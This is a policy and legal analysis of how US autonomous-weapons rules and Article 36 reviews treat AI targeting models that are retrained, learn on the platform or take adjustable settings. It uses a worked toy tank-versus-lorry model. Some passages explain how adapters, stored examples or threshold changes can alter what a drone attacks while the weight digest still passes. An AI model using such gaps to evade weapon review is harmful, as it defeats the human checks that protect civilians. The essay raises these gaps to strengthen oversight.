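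An operator counts as choosing the target when they select a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and let the weapon engage the tanks in it, but not when they select only a model of tank to attack wherever it turns up. Most of Ukraine's AI-guided drones would therefore be exempt from senior review under the US rules, because their pilots pick the target. A drone that can also select targets itself is not exempt, even if its crews normally choose the target.

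An exempt weapon can receive new weights every week without senior review, but it still has to pass tests and a legal review. Commanders may not modify it to operate outside its exemption without senior approval. This limit matters for software because a small update could unlock an autonomous mode on thousands of drones the force already owns.

### When a modified weapon has to return

Under the directive, a modified version of a weapon that has passed senior review needs a new review if its algorithms, intended missions, intended operating environments, intended targets, or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon, so that it falls outside the scope of the earlier approval. The officials must then approve the modified version before formal development and again before fielding.

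A flow chart in the directive presents these rules as questions. A weapon can proceed without senior review if it only engages targets that an operator has selected, if another exemption applies, or if an earlier approval covers it. The chart describes the last case only as a system that is "not substantially different from what was previously approved" and omits the text's list of five features. Someone using the chart alone might compare the software and the targets but forget the enemy's countermeasures, the feature most likely to have prompted the retraining.

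The directive defines neither "substantially" nor "algorithms". The size of the change in the weights would be a poor measure of whether a change is substantial, since the toy model's versions A and B have almost identical weights but only A mistakes the lorry for a tank. An engineer might use "algorithms" for the code that runs the model, which retraining leaves alone, or for the whole calculation including the weights, which retraining always changes. In the second case, someone would still have to decide whether the change was substantial.

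Whether a retrained version needs a new review also depends on how broadly the earlier approval was worded. If officials approved a munition for use against "military ground vehicles" despite "visual concealment", few retrained versions would fall outside that wording. Many would if the approval covered only three models of tank under camouflage nets. A programme office therefore has a reason to ask for broad wording, and the reviewers have to decide how much of it their test evidence supports.

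In practice, the military department or agency that modified a weapon first decides whether the change is substantial, because it owns the weapon and must submit it for review when approval is necessary. Its staff can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, a body of officials that supports the senior reviewers, but they don't have to. The Pentagon must require a written record when a weapon counts as exempt, but the directive doesn't call for one when staff decide that a modified weapon is still within its earlier approval. A service could therefore make a series of these decisions without leaving a record for the senior officials to check.

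The timing of a new senior review suits software poorly. The first of its two stages comes before formal development, but a team that retrains a model in six days holds no preliminary design review to mark that point. The under secretary for policy could settle many of these questions without a new directive, because the 2023 directive lets that official issue guidance on how to apply it. Under such guidance, for example, a retrained model could stay within its approval if its targets are unchanged and it passes a fixed set of tests.

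In cases of urgent military need, the directive also lets any of the four officials involved in senior reviews ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The one-sentence waiver clause does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require a review afterwards. But it covers only the senior review and its checks. The separate duties to test changes and hold a legal review still apply, so a waiver would not allow a unit to load an untested model. In the West Point scenario, a waiver would help only if the officials could grant it within hours.

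### A duty to change quickly and a duty to test

A weapon that nobody can retrain quickly may fail its senior review. The Department of Defense's directive requires tests of AI-based weapons to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram their algorithms "on new input data". Before fielding, senior officials must also verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A weapon that takes six months to retrain arguably does not meet these requirements, although the directive sets no time limit.

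A separate clause requires "appropriate" testing of any change made after a weapon's first full round of operational tests, to ensure that the change hasn't weakened critical safety features. This testing adds to the time an update takes, so if a team can retrain a model in one day but needs ten more to test it, the weapon gets the new version after eleven days.

Officials who want to allow retraining without a new senior review should write that permission, and its limits, into the approval. Otherwise, a programme office might argue that officials who saw a demonstration of rapid retraining have already accepted retrained versions as part of what they approved. The argument has some force, since officials could hardly demand fast updates and then expect each one to take months in review. But a demonstration shows only that engineers can change the weapon, not how versions that don't exist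 yet will behave.

The rules on how much to test reflect an older way of thinking about software, in terms of "operating states" and the transitions between them. A new or revised state calls for additional tests, and changed transitions may call for operational tests of the whole weapon. This works well for a program with separate modes for searching, tracking and attacking, but retraining usually leaves those modes in place and changes which objects move the weapon from one to the next. An official could therefore conclude that retraining has created no new state, even though the weapon now attacks lorries. But the glossary defines a state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", and a literal reader could apply that to a list of weights, in which case every retrained version would need the additional tests.

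The weapon's owner must also watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing, which requires monitoring the weapon after it is fielded. Recent evidence gives some reason to doubt that this always happens. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The survey measured the projects against a 2021 memo on responsible AI, not Directive 3000.09. Some projects were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons.

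### Three changes worked through

Suppose the senior officials have approved a loitering munition that searches open country for enemy tanks and attacks them without a person confirming each one. It runs the toy model with the approved weights. The approval lists tanks as the only targets and nets, paint and smoke as the expected countermeasures. The munition is not exempt from senior review, because it chooses its own targets, does not defend anything and uses lethal force. The only remaining question in the flow chart is whether the earlier approval covers the change.

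The enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and a central team retrains the model on pictures of them. The munition's missions, surroundings and intended targets have not changed. Tyres are not among the countermeasures listed in the first approval, but they serve the same purpose as nets and paint, which the officials considered. A new senior review is probably unnecessary if the retrained model only restores the performance the officials approved. A more cautious official could reasonably disagree, because none of the original tests included tyres. Wording such as "materials that hide a tank's outline" in the first approval would have avoided the dispute.

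This reasoning applies equally to versions A and B, because the directive compares the weapon's intended targets and the force intends both versions to attack only tanks. But version A would still attack the lorry with the pipe. The rule would not require a new senior review of version A, so its owner would have to find the fault in testing, and could do so only if the test set included a lorry with a long load.

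The force could also leave the approved weights unchanged. The munition would then miss most of the disguised tanks, but no new review would follow, because the rule on returning for review applies only to modified weapons. Whether this is the safer course depends on what the munition does when it fails to find a tank. An approver who looks only at the paperwork might assume that it is safer, but the required monitoring should show what the munition does in those cases.

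Now suppose the team adds supply lorries to the model's classes and to the target list. The intended targets clearly differ, and the mission probably does too, since attacking supplies behind the front is a different task from stopping tanks. Whether the difference is substantial depends on the new class. If the munition already attacks T-72 tanks, adding the T-90 leaves the risk to civilians much the same. Adding lorries raises that risk, because civilians drive them too and use the same roads. The munition should go back to the senior officials for both approvals, unless the original approval already included lorries. It would be exempt if an operator selected each lorry and the munition had no other mode.

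Finally, suppose each munition gains software that retrains its model every night on what its sensors recorded on patrol that day. Adding this software is a change to the algorithms on any reading, and nobody tested the original weapon with it. The modified weapon should go back for senior review before fielding.

If the officials approve the learning software, the directive gives little guidance on the changes the software then makes, and no clause deals with a weapon that learns during operation. The flow chart begins when somebody proposes a weapon or a modification for development or fielding, which doesn't happen when a munition produces new weights overnight. The duty to test "any further changes" has no exception for changes that the weapon makes to itself, so on a plain reading somebody would have to test each night's version. Ten munitions would produce 300 versions in 30 nights.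 Automated tests, which the directive encourages, might handle that number, but a munition out of contact would have to run them on board.

Small nightly changes can also add up to a substantial one. Suppose that each night's training moves 0.01 of weight from the tank's outline to its gun barrel. The lorry with the pipe starts with a score of 0.57 and gains 0.005 a night, while the tank with tyres starts at 0.56 and gains 0.006. With the threshold at 0.70, the munition begins to recognise the disguised tank on night 24, but on night 26 it also begins to report the lorry as a tank. Nobody who compared each version only with the previous night's would see a substantial difference. The directive's wording helps here because it compares a modified weapon with the one that the officials approved. But it doesn't require anyone to repeat the comparison each night, so a munition could attack the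 lorry on night 26 before anyone had looked at the new weights.

### How officials and critics read the directive

Pentagon officials presented the 2023 directive as a continuation of the 2012 version. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official account, attributed the update to changes in technology, the department's structure and the security environment, and stated that the core was unchanged. The revision tied AI-based weapons to the ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020 and to its 2022 responsible AI strategy. It also created the working group, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The working group may be the most useful addition for a changed weapon, since a service can ask it whether a particular update needs senior review.

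Human Rights Watch (2023) also found the basic structure unchanged and saw that as a missed opportunity. It welcomed new design limits and review requirements but criticised the waiver, the ambiguity of key terms and some of the amended definitions. The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time, referred to "further intervention by a human operator". The 2023 version drops "human", which probably makes little practical difference because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. The lack of a measure for "substantially" matters much more to anyone deciding whether a retrained model needs a new review.

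Other critics thought the revision was meant to speed up deployment. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, wrote that it seemed designed to help bring autonomous weapons into the arsenal. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense agreed that it made approval easier, because a programme office could now see what it had to do. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch told the outlet that the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint". The text partly supports her, because it bans no category of autonomous weapon and requires evidence that engineers can change a weapon quickly. However, a clear procedure can still stop a bad weapon if officials use it and the evidence is good.

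The definitions are still being debated during the rewrite. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing terms instead of replacing them. CSIS wants to widen the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, even when it runs far from the drone. A wider definition would also matter when judging changes, because if software at a headquarters chooses the targets, retraining a model there can alter what a drone attacks while every file on the drone keeps its approved digest.

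Very little is public about how the Pentagon has applied the directive, and DefenseScoop (2026) described it as "largely unforthcoming" on the subject. In 2023 Breaking Defense contrasted the Pentagon's position with a clearer statement from 2019 and was still waiting for answers to renewed questions. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Taken literally, that would mean no AI-based weapon then in use needed senior review, but it leaves open what senior officials had reviewed for future use. The same article, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes new targeting doctrine that anticipates AI starting actions while people monitor it. Without a published decision on a modified weapon, outsiders cannot tell how strictly the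 Pentagon interprets "substantially", and programme offices have no public precedent to follow.

### The "material change" test for counter-drone weapons

The Pentagon has since adopted a different test for one group of systems. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approvals of equipment that detects or stops drones. If one of the armed services has already reviewed a weapon's safety, the memo rules out a second review while the system, its configuration and its use stay the same, "unless a material change creates a new risk". The wording comes from an official release reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. (The Defense Department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025.)

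This test governs safety reviews and does not replace the senior review. It may matter more for counter-drone weapons, because many of them are exempt from senior review. A supervised gun that protects a base from drones falls under the exemption for local defence, and a jammer can fall under the exemption for non-lethal force. When engineers retrain the model in such a weapon, a safety review may be one of the few times someone outside the programme looks at the change.

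The memo focuses on the effect of a change, while Directive 3000.09 lists the features to compare. The memo's approach suits retrained models better, since version A of the toy model creates a new risk even though its intended targets are the same. But "material" has no public measure either, and the memo discourages a repeat review unless the change is both material and creates a new risk. It is also unclear whether new weights count as a new "configuration" under the memo. If they do, the limit on repeat reviews doesn't apply to a retrained weapon at all. ExecutiveGov summarises the rule without that word, and under that version a repeat review would be harder to justify.

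The rest of the memo puts pressure on reviewers to approve requests. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* that they must treat delay as an operational risk. Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation, and if an approver has not acted within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office. When tests suggest low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim or time-limited approvals, which could suit a retrained model if the time limit leads to a proper second review. Legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need.

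ExecutiveGov reports that reviewers must also use approvals and test results from other services and agencies. For frozen software, this can save work with little loss. But if two services bought the same counter-drone gun and retrained it separately, they would have different models, and one service's tests would be weak evidence of how the other's model performs. Before relying on each other's results, the services could compare digests to check whether they have the same files.

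Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo dated 5 November. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes changes that mostly concern lawyers' roles. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of the counter-drone task force, instead of through a deputy general counsel. The new copy also drops a line about coordinating a "fielding review" with that deputy. Vincent reports no change to the material-change test.

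A service usually has to test a retrained model before it can tell whether the change creates a new risk. A counter-drone gun that has learned to recognise a new kind of small drone might also begin to mistake birds or light aircraft for drones. If the service skips the review because it has decided there is no new risk, it may never run the test that would have revealed one.

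## Reviewing the legality of a weapon that changes

In the United States, even a weapon exempt from senior review needs a legal review. Legal writers disagree about how long that review remains valid once the software starts to change.

### What reviewers ask, and who must hold a review

Article 36 is part of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under it, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers can therefore clear a weapon, reject it or allow it under conditions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) gives the example of a robotic vehicle with a machine gun. In tests, the vehicle tells combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good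 weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewers could give commanders a checklist that limits its use to the conditions in which it performed well.

Following the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, American reviewers first ask whether a weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or belongs to a prohibited category. If it passes, they consider restrictions on its use, along with training and rules of engagement.

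Reviewers of a rifle can largely leave the choice of target to soldiers and commanders, who must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. An autonomous weapon's software makes part of that choice, so reviewers must also ask whether the weapon makes it harder for a commander to obey these rules. A model that mistakes a lorry for a tank raises a legal problem as well as a technical one. International law sets no maximum error rate, although some lawyers propose that a model should do at least as well as a trained human operator.

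Article 36 does not require a weapon to be effective. A drone that fails to recognise tanks covered in tyres may be useless, but failing to attack a lawful target does not break any rule. The legal questions begin when somebody changes the drone so that it can find the tanks again.

More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but a 2019 count cited by Buchan found that fewer than 20 countries were known to carry out legal reviews. The United States and Israel are not parties but hold reviews anyway. The United States denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which would bind states outside the treaty. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, sees growing agreement on a more basic customary duty for states to make sure they can use their weapons lawfully. Buchan finds a similar duty in the Geneva Conventions, which the United States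 has joined, because they oblige states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the law of war. By that argument, the United States must review a weapon before fielding it but need not start while the weapon is under study.

American lawyers rarely need to settle that dispute, because Pentagon policy already requires a review. DoD Directive 2311.01, on the department's law of war programme, calls for legal review of all new or modified weapons, according to the Lieber Institute. Directive 3000.09 applies the same process to autonomous weapons. But the Pentagon can change its policy more easily than a party to the protocol can get out of its treaty obligation.

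US policy is also narrower because it covers only weapons and weapon systems. Article 36 also covers "means" of warfare, which include equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack. A recognition model on a drone is part of the weapon system under either, since the drone cannot pick a target without it. A model at headquarters that only suggests targets is harder to classify. Israel's Lavender system marks suspected members of armed groups for human analysts to check, and Buchan considers it a means of warfare. On that view, a party to the protocol would have to review such a system, and review it again after a big enough change, while the United States might retrain one without a legal weapons review.

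### When a retrained weapon counts as new

The protocol does not define "new", and states usually keep their reviews secret, so there is little public precedent. Most governments and lawyers who have addressed the question accept that some modifications make an old weapon new, but they disagree about which ones. The table applies five tests to retrained versions A and B of the toy model. Both versions find the disguised tank, but A also reports the lorry with a pipe. Buchan quotes the British and Red Cross wording, and the Lieber Institute describes the American rules.

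| Test | What calls for a review | Version B | Version A |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoD Directive 2311.01 | Any new or modified weapon | Review | Review |
| British policy, 2016 | Any change in a system's use or capability | Review, because it can now find tanks it used to miss | Review |
| Red Cross guide, 2006 | A change of function, or any modification after an earlier review | Review | Review |
| US Army Regulation 27-53 | A modification by soldiers that substantially changes the intended use or expected effects | Probably no review | Review, if tests have revealed the mistake |
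| Buchan | A material change | Probably no review | Review, if tests have revealed the mistake |

An Army drone falls under both American rules, which can lead to different results for version B. Directive 2311.01 requires a review of any modification. Under the Army regulation, the first legal opinion seems to remain valid until a modification substantially changes the weapon's use or effects, though the wording concerns changes made by soldiers rather than by a contractor's central team. It is safer to give every retrained version at least a short written review and reserve the full procedure for versions that change what the weapon attacks or how often it makes mistakes.

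The argument for a low threshold for a new legal review is that retraining can change the function that lawyers review. Pump Court Chambers considers an update more than cosmetic if it changes how a system selects or engages targets. On this view, each software release requires another review, even if a team releases updates every week.

Buchan prefers a higher threshold for a new review, arguing that reviewers need not follow a weapon continuously. A force needs another review if it modifies software that defends its own computer networks so that the software can attack the enemy's, but not if it makes a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel. A retrained recognition model is a harder case because its purpose stays the same while the objects the weapon attacks may change.

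As under the counter-drone memo, lawyers who use the higher threshold for review need test results before they can decide whether a review is due. The tests must also cover more than the first lorry, which version B scores at 0.675, just under the 0.70 needed to report a tank. A lorry with a slightly longer pipe might have marks of 0.95, 0.4 and 0.0. The approved version would give this lorry 0.595 and ignore it, but version B would give it 0.7125 and report a tank. A reviewer who sees only a list of correct and incorrect answers could miss this danger, which scores for civilian objects that came close to 0.70 would reveal.

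Each state that uses a shared weapon must make its own legal decision about it. The Red Cross guide requires a buyer to hold its own review rather than rely on the seller's or another state's, and Britain does so even when another country's forces already use the equipment. If five parties to the protocol receive version B and each considers the update a material change, they will need five reviews, though all five could use the same test results.

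### Whether lawyers can clear a weapon that keeps learning

Central retraining produces a finished version that reviewers can examine. Some writers have concluded that a review before fielding has no value for a weapon that learns on the platform. GIGA (2026), a research institute in Hamburg, argues that if a weapon's behaviour evolves unpredictably in use, earlier findings no longer describe it, so a state that fields such a weapon cannot show that it has complied with Article 36. GIGA accepts that lawyers can, in principle, review a model that stops learning before deployment.

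A similar warning is that learning could invalidate a review as soon as the force uses the weapon. Kwik takes this seriously but considers it often overstated, because changing individual weights does not fundamentally alter how a model behaves. That is fair for a model with millions of weights, where any single one matters little, but learning usually changes many weights together. In the toy model, moving 0.05 from one weight to another changes whether the drone attacks the first lorry.

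GIGA's premises support a narrower conclusion. Reviewers who cannot predict what a weapon will learn can still complete their review by refusing to clear it, or by clearing it only with learning switched off. In the tyre scenario, the second option would mean the drones flew with fixed weights until a central update arrived. Buchan argues that technical experts must satisfy reviewers that an AI weapon is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewers may limit the weapon to defence or to stable surroundings, or require direct human control. If those limits are impossible or inadequate, the state must not field the weapon.

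GIGA also warns that a learning weapon may begin to behave unlawfully without its operators noticing. No review held before fielding can detect this, which is a good reason to monitor any learning weapon that is approved.

Another approach is to review the learning process and its limits instead of each set of weights. Its supporters distinguish between improving how a weapon pursues a fixed goal and giving it new behaviour. For example, a gun could learn to aim ahead of a moving target or to recognise civilians better, but not to fire closer to civilians than the first review assumed or to loosen a limit on the use of force. As long as learning cannot increase the risk of an unlawful attack, the original conclusion still holds and nobody needs to repeat the review.

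Proving that learning cannot increase the risk is difficult. Reviewers would need to know everything the software might learn from any situation it might encounter, and nobody can test that for a complex model in a changing battle. The approach is more realistic when limits outside the model restrict what it can do, whatever it learns.

It is hard to find a suitable limit on learning for the tyre scenario. A mine-hunting sensor can learn under the rule that it may add objects to the inspection list but never remove one. The matching rule for an attack drone would be never to attack anything that the approved version would have ignored. But the approved version ignores tanks with tyres, so the drone could never learn to attack them, as it needs to. The rule would instead have to forbid learning that adds civilian objects to the drone's targets. To obey it, the drone would need to identify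 which unfamiliar objects are civilian, and it would hardly need to learn if it could already tell a disguised tank from a lorry.

If a central team retrains the weapon using labelled pictures of both tanks and lorries, lawyers could approve the process in advance, on the condition that each new version has the same targets and makes no more mistakes about civilian objects than before in a fixed set of tests. A drone that learns alone from unlabelled images gives reviewers too little to approve, although a person could supply the missing labels.

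### Repeating the review during service

Kwik proposes "Iterative Review", in which lawyers treat every approval as provisional. They keep reviewing the weapon after fielding, collect evidence from operations without waiting for complaints, and revise the approval quickly when that evidence changes their view. Regulators already use similar methods to certify drugs, and software companies use them for commercial products.

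The proposal also covers faults in weapons that have not changed. Kwik imagines drones that pass thorough tests and then kill several civilians because the model misidentifies people when it sees a local clothing pattern from a certain angle. Most rules on repeating a review would not apply, since nobody modified the drones, and their digests would still match. But the force now knows about a fault that was there from the start. Kwik suggests that reviewers could bar the drones from regions where people commonly wear such patterns.

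Australia's 2024 guide, which Buchan quotes, extends the legal review of autonomous weapons to their time in service. Belgium requires another evaluation if relevant information appears after its review commission has dealt with a weapon. Kwik cites the Belgian rule as an example of reviews during development, but the quoted wording does not limit the rule to that stage.

Article 36 is an obstacle to making repeated review compulsory because it mentions study, development, acquisition and adoption, but not use. Kwik accepts this and presents the proposal as good practice rather than existing law. Supporters can reply that development continues while engineers, or the weapon itself, are still training the model. That is a reasonable reading for a weapon that learns, but it does not cover drones that have a hidden fault and whose models no longer change.

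If lawyers examine only what a weapon has already learned, the weapon may by then have fought for weeks with behaviour that nobody had reviewed. To prevent this, each review must cover the weapon's present behaviour and everything it could plausibly learn before the next review.

Lawyers could not calculate a safe interval between reviews without a cap on how much the software can change each night. Suppose the software in the toy model cannot move more than 0.01 of weight a night. In the earlier example, weight moved from the tank's outline to its barrel, and the munition began to report the first lorry on night 26. The lawyers would not know in advance which way the weight would move, so they should assume the worst case. For this lorry, that is a move from the tracks, where its mark is 0.0, to the barrel, where its mark is 0.9. Its score would then rise by 0.009 a night, from 0.57 to 0.705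 on night 15, so the next review would have to take place within 14 nights. The lawyers would have to repeat this calculation for other civilian objects.

Repeated review would help in the tyre scenario mainly after the update. If a force released version A and a crew then reported that a drone had attacked a lorry, the lawyers could reopen the approval at once, without arguing about whether retraining had made the weapon new. But Kwik expects an institutional change to take longer than the month that the imagined drone operation lasts. In the meantime, commanders would have to watch the results of their own attacks and restrict the weapon themselves. The monitoring would also be expensive, especially for smaller states.

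### What states and the Red Cross have said

In 2018 China gave the UN talks on autonomous weapons a list of five defining features, and in 2022 it used the same features to describe the weapons it considers unacceptable. One is evolution, meaning that a device learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect. Another is that nobody can stop the device once it has started. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, a drone that retrains itself every night but has an off switch would not fit the description.

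The US-led Political Declaration on military AI, launched in 2023, recognizes that some military systems will learn or receive continuous updates. Under it, states should use monitoring or similar processes to make sure these systems have not lost critical safety features. The declaration is voluntary, and GIGA considers such commitments clearly insufficient without a treaty and a way to verify compliance.

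The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Since 2021 it has described unpredictable weapons as those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ban would probably cover a drone that changes its own weights while out of contact, but might not cover one that receives tested updates from a central source, if the tests gave its users a sound idea of what it would do.

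Governments have negotiated over autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the convention's expert group, describes autonomous weapons much as Directive 3000.09 does, and its description applies whether or not the weapon learns. At a consultation in January 2026, some participants complained that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability had been removed, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. One delegation wanted to ban unpredictable systems. American and Russian diplomats had kept a predictability requirement out of the September text, though it would have been the most useful rule for judging a weapon that learns.

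The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed. According to another UN transcript, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no legal standards beyond existing humanitarian law. If other states read the text the same way, it will give reviewers no new test for a retrained weapon.

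The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The expert group instead has two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate.

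Reviewers will therefore have to rely mainly on existing law until at least 2028. If a treaty follows, a weapon fielded today may still be in service. Buchan argues that a state must review a weapon again whenever the state's legal obligations change, even if the weapon has not.

### A working list for the reviewer

An approval should identify the reviewed version by its digest and include conditions that a commander can apply without knowing how the model works:

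- The weapon may attack only the kinds of target, and operate only in the terrain and weather, that the tests covered.
- On-platform learning stays off unless the review expressly allows it and limits how far the weights can move before the next review.
- A person confirms each target wherever the tests found too many mistakes or included too few civilian objects.
- The approval lapses on a fixed date unless the lawyers renew it.

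Much of the evidence is in the developer's hands, so the force should secure access to it in the contract. Pump Court Chambers recommends version control and change logs that show exactly what each release alters, with test results attached to every update. For a retrained recognition model, a reviewer should ask for:

- the old and new versions' results on the same images, with missed targets and false reports of civilian objects counted separately;
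- the civilian objects that scored closest to the threshold;
- the source of the new training images, and whether an enemy could have influenced them;
- the engineers' explanation of why the new version performs well, since Buchan warns that good results without one may be "more luck than judgement".

The lawyers should reopen the review when any of these things happens:

- The force adds a target, a mission, a sensor or an operating environment.
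- A new version reports a civilian object that the reviewed version ignored.
- An attack or a later test reveals a fault, even one that was always there.
- The enemy finds a way to make civilian objects look like targets, for example by altering a school bus so that the model takes it for a military vehicle.
- The state accepts a new legal obligation.

Someone near the front line may have to make these decisions quickly. Article 36 does not specify who must conduct a review, and Buchan accepts that a commander can do it, probably with a legal adviser. Article 82 of the same protocol requires states to make such advisers available, and the United States has not objected to this. But a unit's lawyer may have no engineer to consult and may not know every branch of law that applies. Buchan therefore doubts that commanders and their advisers can always review complex AI.

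The US Army currently sends reviews to its National Security Law Division. In their Lieber Institute article on the tyre scenario, two officers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, call this a single point of failure that cannot keep up with changes at the front. They suggest that unit lawyers could write preliminary reviews, with higher levels giving final approval as a weapon matures. Alternatively, headquarters could review the basic weapon and leave modifications to lawyers at theatre level, such as those of the command for Europe and Africa. A third option is a faster central board that uses AI-enabled screening to identify urgent cases.

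The second proposal suits the tyre scenario best. An update needed within hours cannot wait for a distant office, and even the ten-day limit for legal reviews in the Pentagon's counter-drone memo would be too long. If headquarters had already approved retraining on disguised tanks and set the tests, a theatre lawyer could compare the new results with the old ones and decide the same day. The lawyer would reject version A because of the first lorry, and would also reject version B if the tests included the longer pipe. Headquarters should still decide whether to add lorries to the target list.

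A unit's lawyer should be able to advise an immediate restriction on any version, including one that headquarters has cleared, but not to approve wider use. A mistaken restriction may cost the unit the use of its drones for a few hours, whereas a mistaken approval could lead to an attack on a civilian vehicle. McKee and Colclough's preliminary reviews could start during peacetime experiments, when engineers are available to answer questions and a mistake is less likely to kill anyone.

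## Freezing the weights and leaving some parameters adjustable

A unit that cannot wait for new weights can still change a weapon's settings. In one scheme, the force freezes the model's weights, so their digest always matches the one on record. Named people can then adjust a short list of parameters within set ranges. For the toy model, a unit's commander might be allowed to set the threshold between 0.70 and 0.90 and draw the search area anywhere inside a larger region. The weapon rejects a settings file if a value is outside its range or the wrong person has signed it. The code that makes this check must also be frozen, because otherwise someone could widen the ranges and then change the settings.

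Approvers like frozen weights because they can test them once. How far the test results still apply later depends on which settings people can change.

### What each setting can change

The settings in this table run from the least to the most influence on what the weapon does.

| Setting | Example of a change | What a matching digest of the weights still proves |
|---|---|---|
| Area and time limits | The drone searches a different valley | The model gives any image the same label and score as in the tests |
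| Confidence threshold | The drone reports objects that score 0.60, not just 0.70 | Labels and scores are the same, but more objects count as targets |
| Target list | The drone may attack rocket launchers as well as tanks | Labels and scores are the same, but the drone acts on more of the labels |
| Stored reference examples | The unit adds a picture of a tank with tyres | The model describes each image in the same numbers, but the drone may match them to a different label |
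| Normalisation statistics | The unit loads averages for a snowy landscape | The weights are the same, but an image may get a different label and score |
| Adapter | The unit loads a small file of extra weights | The original weights are still there, and removing the adapter restores them |

Area and time limits determine which objects the drone encounters but don't change how the model scores them. These limits still matter because a drone tested in open country would encounter many more civilian vehicles in a town. The drone applies the threshold and the target list after the model has scored an object, so they cannot correct a bad score.

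Stored reference examples can do more than a threshold. In some recognition systems, the model turns each image into a list of numbers, and the software looks for the closest match among stored examples. The toy model's three marks can serve as this list. The tank with tyres has marks of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5. It scores 0.56 and the lorry with the pipe scores 0.57, so any threshold low enough to include the tank also includes the lorry. Suppose instead that the unit stores that tank's marks, and the drone also reports any object within a distance of 0.30 from them. (The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.) Another tank with tyres, with marks of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.4, is 0.17 away, so the drone reports it. The lorry is 0.55 away, so the drone ignores it.

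Storing a single picture has therefore solved the problem without new weights. But if someone stores a picture of the lorry and labels it a tank, the drone will attack similar lorries, and the digest of the weights will still match.

Normalisation statistics affect every later step of the calculation. Many models rescale their internal signals by subtracting a stored average and dividing by a measure of spread. Suppose a signal is 60 and the spread is 10. With a stored average of 50, the model passes on 1, and with an average of 40, it passes on 2. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's experiment, recalculating these averages alone changed the model's accuracy, mostly for the better. Loading one of a few tested sets of statistics, such as one for snow and one for desert, is safer than letting the drone calculate its own. Training software usually saves the statistics in the same file as the weights,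 so engineers have to store them separately to keep the digest of the weights unchanged when the statistics change.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights whose output the weapon adds to that of the frozen weights. In low-rank adaptation, a common design, engineers build the adapter from two thin tables of numbers. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but tables of 1,000 by 4 and 4 by 1,000 hold only 8,000 numbers. The adapter file is therefore less than 1 per cent of the full layer's size and much easier to send over a poor radio link.

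But a small adapter file can have a large effect. In the toy model, adding an adapter of +0.30, −0.30 and 0.00 to the approved weights gives the weights of version A, which mistakes the lorry for a tank. The drone would pass the digest check, because its stored weights are still the approved ones, but it would attack the lorry. An approver should treat an adapter as a new version of the model, with its own digest, tests and legal review, even if the supplier describes it as a setting.

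### Same weights, different attacks

Even adjusting the threshold can change most of what a weapon attacks. Suppose a drone observes 1,000 objects, 20 of which are valid targets, and attacks every object it reports as a target. The numbers of detections and false alarms below are invented.

| Threshold | Valid targets attacked | Other objects attacked | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
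| 0.9 | 12 of 20 | 2 of 980 | 14% |
| 0.6 | 18 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 73% |

Lowering the threshold detects six more targets and adds 47 wrong engagements, or nearly eight for each extra target. The model's weights and scores are identical in both rows. An approver who was shown only the detection rate would see an improvement from 60 to 90 per cent.

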